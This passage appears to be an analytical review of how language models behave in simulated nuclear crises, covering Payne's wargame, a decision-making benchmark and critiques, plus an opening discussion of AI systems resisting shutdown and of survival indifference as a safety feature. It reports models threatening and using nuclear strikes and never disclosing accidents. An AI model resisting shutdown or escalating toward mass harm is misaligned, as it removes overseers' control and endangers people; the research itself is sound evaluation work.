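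This reason no longer applies if the agent ignores later rounds or knows that it is playing the last one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system may gain nothing by continuing to operate if its task is complete or another system can take over. An agent with many copies might therefore accept losing one for a small gain.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes indifference to survival as a safety feature, because a system that did not care whether it survived would not resist being switched off. Such a system would also lack one motive for the attack that Salib and Goldstein fear. But if it still cared about a goal that nobody else would pursue, it would have an indirect reason to resist shutdown. If it were truly indifferent to survival, an opponent could deter it only by threatening something its objective includes, such as the success of its task.

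## How language models act in simulated nuclear crises

The designer of a simple program decides whether its objective includes a penalty for destruction. Researchers can't look up such a penalty in a large language model, so they have put models in charge of simulated nuclear powers and recorded how far the models escalate. The models often threaten nuclear attack and sometimes carry out limited strikes, but hardly ever choose an all-out strike. Whether these results are evidence about self-interest depends on how each simulation defines winning and what a player loses through destruction.

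### Earlier wargames

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, with a single model playing every country in each game. The models could choose actions ranging from building trade links to launching a nuclear attack. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that most of the models escalated. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

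Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Neither of the two larger studies from 2026 compared models with people.

### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while Beta had a larger army.

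Each turn has three phases:

1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces a move and then chooses one, which may be different.

The models move at the same time, and each learns afterwards what the other announced and did. They choose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number for its severity, but the models see only the descriptions.

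| Severity | Number of actions | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | 1 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion and a threat against the other side's forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of all-out attack |
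| 1,000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

Payne also added accidents. When a player chooses an action at 125 or above, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that player knows the change was accidental.

### What victory and devastation were worth

A number called the territory balance decides who wins. Each turn it moves towards the player who chose the more severe action, and it moves further when the gap between the two actions is larger. A player wins outright when the balance reaches 5 in its favour. If neither player does this by the last turn, the one who is ahead wins.

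Nuclear exchanges reduce both sides' forces. If both players launched an all-out attack in the same turn, each would lose 70% of its conventional forces and the game would end. But Payne describes no scoring penalty for that ending or for civilian deaths.

The score is relative because one side's gain in territory is always the other's loss. It gives a player no reason to avoid damage that falls equally on both sides, so the game is a better test of the desire to win than of self-interest.

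The models also read about national survival, allies and credibility, which may have influenced their choices, so the simulation isn't a pure test of either. Payne assumed that a rational player would seek its state's security, but acknowledges that the code does not make this explicit.

### How far the models escalated

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how many times it reached each level.

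| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or above | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| 850 or above | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| All-out attack, including accidents | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |
| All-out attack by choice | 0 | 1 (7%) | 0 |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, and the resulting 95% figure drew wide attention. The figure slightly blurs the difference between threats and strikes, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. It also counts games rather than moves. According to the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose actions at 450 or above in at most 11% of its moves.

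Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents. It had chosen a final warning (950) in one case and several limited strikes (725) in the other. The post objects that Payne describes GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top level, even though accidents could only escalate a crisis. This objection is fair, though Payne also states clearly that GPT-5.2 did not choose those attacks. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent about one.

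Gemini made the only deliberate all-out attack, on turn 4 of a scenario about a feared first strike. According to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, while hesitation meant annihilation. On those terms, striking first was more likely to bring victory than mutual destruction. In another game, Gemini threatened to attack cities unless its opponent stopped, writing that "we either win together or perish together", but it did not carry out the threat.

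No game ended in mutual destruction, which the rules define as both sides launching all-out attacks, but the sample is too small to rule it out. Claude made no all-out attack in its 14 games, yet a model with a 19% chance of making one in each game would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for about 7% of moves. When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without giving ground. Payne suggests that training may make surrender hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

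A simpler explanation is that a side lost territory if it conceded more than its opponent, and the scoring did not reward a settlement. This may also explain why threats seldom worked, since backing down would have brought an opponent closer to defeat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

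| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average severity without | Average severity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Deadlines barely changed how severely Claude and Gemini acted, but they made GPT-5.2 act much more severely. GPT-5.2 reached 450 on one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and on all eight it played with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a limited nuclear strike and won.

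Claude's results worsened with deadlines mainly because its opponents changed. Without deadlines, it had won by escalating further than its rivals would. At low levels of severity, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions at severity levels between 200 and 500 went beyond its announcement. In the deadline games, GPT-5.2 beat it all three times.

Payne thinks that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure could overcome this reluctance. The model may instead have been responding to the rules, under which a strike on the last turn cannot bring retaliation and the score doesn't include what would happen to the two countries afterwards. GPT-5.2 also defected in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma.

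Payne acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of deadlines, because each deadline came with a different story. Two of the four deadline scenarios described defeat as the destruction of the player's state or government. If giving way is as bad as mutual destruction, a player risks nothing more by fighting. But GPT-5.2 also used a nuclear weapon in the mineral contest, which did not threaten the state's survival. The pattern was similar in separate simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, where first nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional war rather than when the state itself was collapsing.

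Games between copies of the same model also varied widely. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear alert, while two copies of Claude finished in seven turns, after one of them threatened an all-out attack.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues used individual prompts instead of a long game, which let them collect many more responses. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

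In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The scenarios have no correct answer, and no opponent responds. The table shows how often each model recommended the nuclear options, and how often it gave the same answer all five times it was asked.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
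|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |

The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranges from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these answers recommend threats. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000 in this study, yet it escalated to 450 or above in all of Payne's deadline games. A low rate of nuclear use in answers to single questions is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when it is losing a long contest.

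All five runs gave the same recommendation on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

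Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence calling the situation a threat to the country's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, the sentences raised the rate of nuclear recommendations from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 21% to 25% for GLM and from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

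Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Gemini was the model that most often recommended no escalation, but it rejected cooperation in 69% of its arms-control answers. Nearly all the models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### Roles, menus and missing stakes

In both studies the models play a role. Payne's briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so when Gemini wrote that unpredictability was one of its tools, it may have been following the briefing. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style, and that a briefing strong enough to determine their behaviour would have made them act alike. GPT-5.2, for instance, never used unpredictability as a strategy. Payne's argument shows that the role doesn't explain the differences between the models, but the role could still have made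 all of them more aggressive than they would otherwise be.

Critics also question the use of invented states. Payne defends a setting that resembles the Cold War because it lets models draw on what they have read about strategy. But the models may simply repeat that material. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It also quotes *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which attributes escalation to training text that contains a lot about coercive strategy and relatively little about de-escalation.

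League and Dawson, analysts at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the game's goals are responsible instead. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, in which the AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

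This fits the scoring problem in Payne's game, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also let the players write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running a single scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Jensen and colleagues defend fixed menus of answers because these let researchers change one thing at a time and compare thousands of answers. They also tested the menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation responses, but across all subjects, most of the alternatives they wrote were close to the answers they usually gave. The menu was more restrictive for arms control, where models rejected both options, cooperating and refusing, in 14 of 24 responses. All 14 proposed cooperating on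 certain conditions instead.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The benchmark has far more data, but repetition only reduces random error. If a prompt pushes a model towards escalation, the average of a thousand runs will still include that bias.

No simulation can provide real stakes. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and argues that simulations can still improve strategic theory if researchers check them against human reasoning. League and Dawson add that human players in wargames are also more inclined to act than real leaders. These are good reasons to continue the research, but a model's move in a game is not evidence that it would accept its own destruction, because the losses fall on an imaginary country, or on one the model is only advising, and not on the model itself.

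### What a better test would fix in advance

To test whether a model will accept mutual destruction, researchers would need to settle several things before the first run:

- **The payoffs.** Mutual destruction should be the worst result for each player and clearly worse than giving way. The payoffs should include what happens after the last turn.
- **The objective.** Some runs should tell the model to maximise its own payoff, some should tell it to finish ahead, and some should state no goal.
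- **The other player's move.** The model should know how likely the other player is to defect, so that a gamble on the other backing down does not look like a willingness to be ruined.
- **The options.** The menu should include a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and some runs should let the model write its own move.
- **The ending and the story.** The same payoffs should appear with and without a deadline, and both as a nuclear crisis and as a game with neutral labels.
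- **The count.** Researchers should record what the model chose, separately from any accident, and decide the model version and number of runs beforehand.

A game of chicken with payoffs of 5, 3, −10 and 0 would suit such a test. The table shows each move's average value to an agent that maximises its own payoff and to one that maximises its relative score.

| Chance that the other defects | Own payoff: cooperate | Own payoff: defect | Relative score: cooperate | Relative score: defect |
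|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.85 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

At 5%, both agents defect, so the move doesn't show which objective the model has. At 100%, the self-interested agent gives way and the agent trying to win chooses ruin. A model that defects at 100% after correctly stating the outcome of each move has knowingly chosen mutual destruction. The instruction explains this choice if the model defects only when told to finish ahead. A model that also defects when told to maximise its own payoff is not following that objective.
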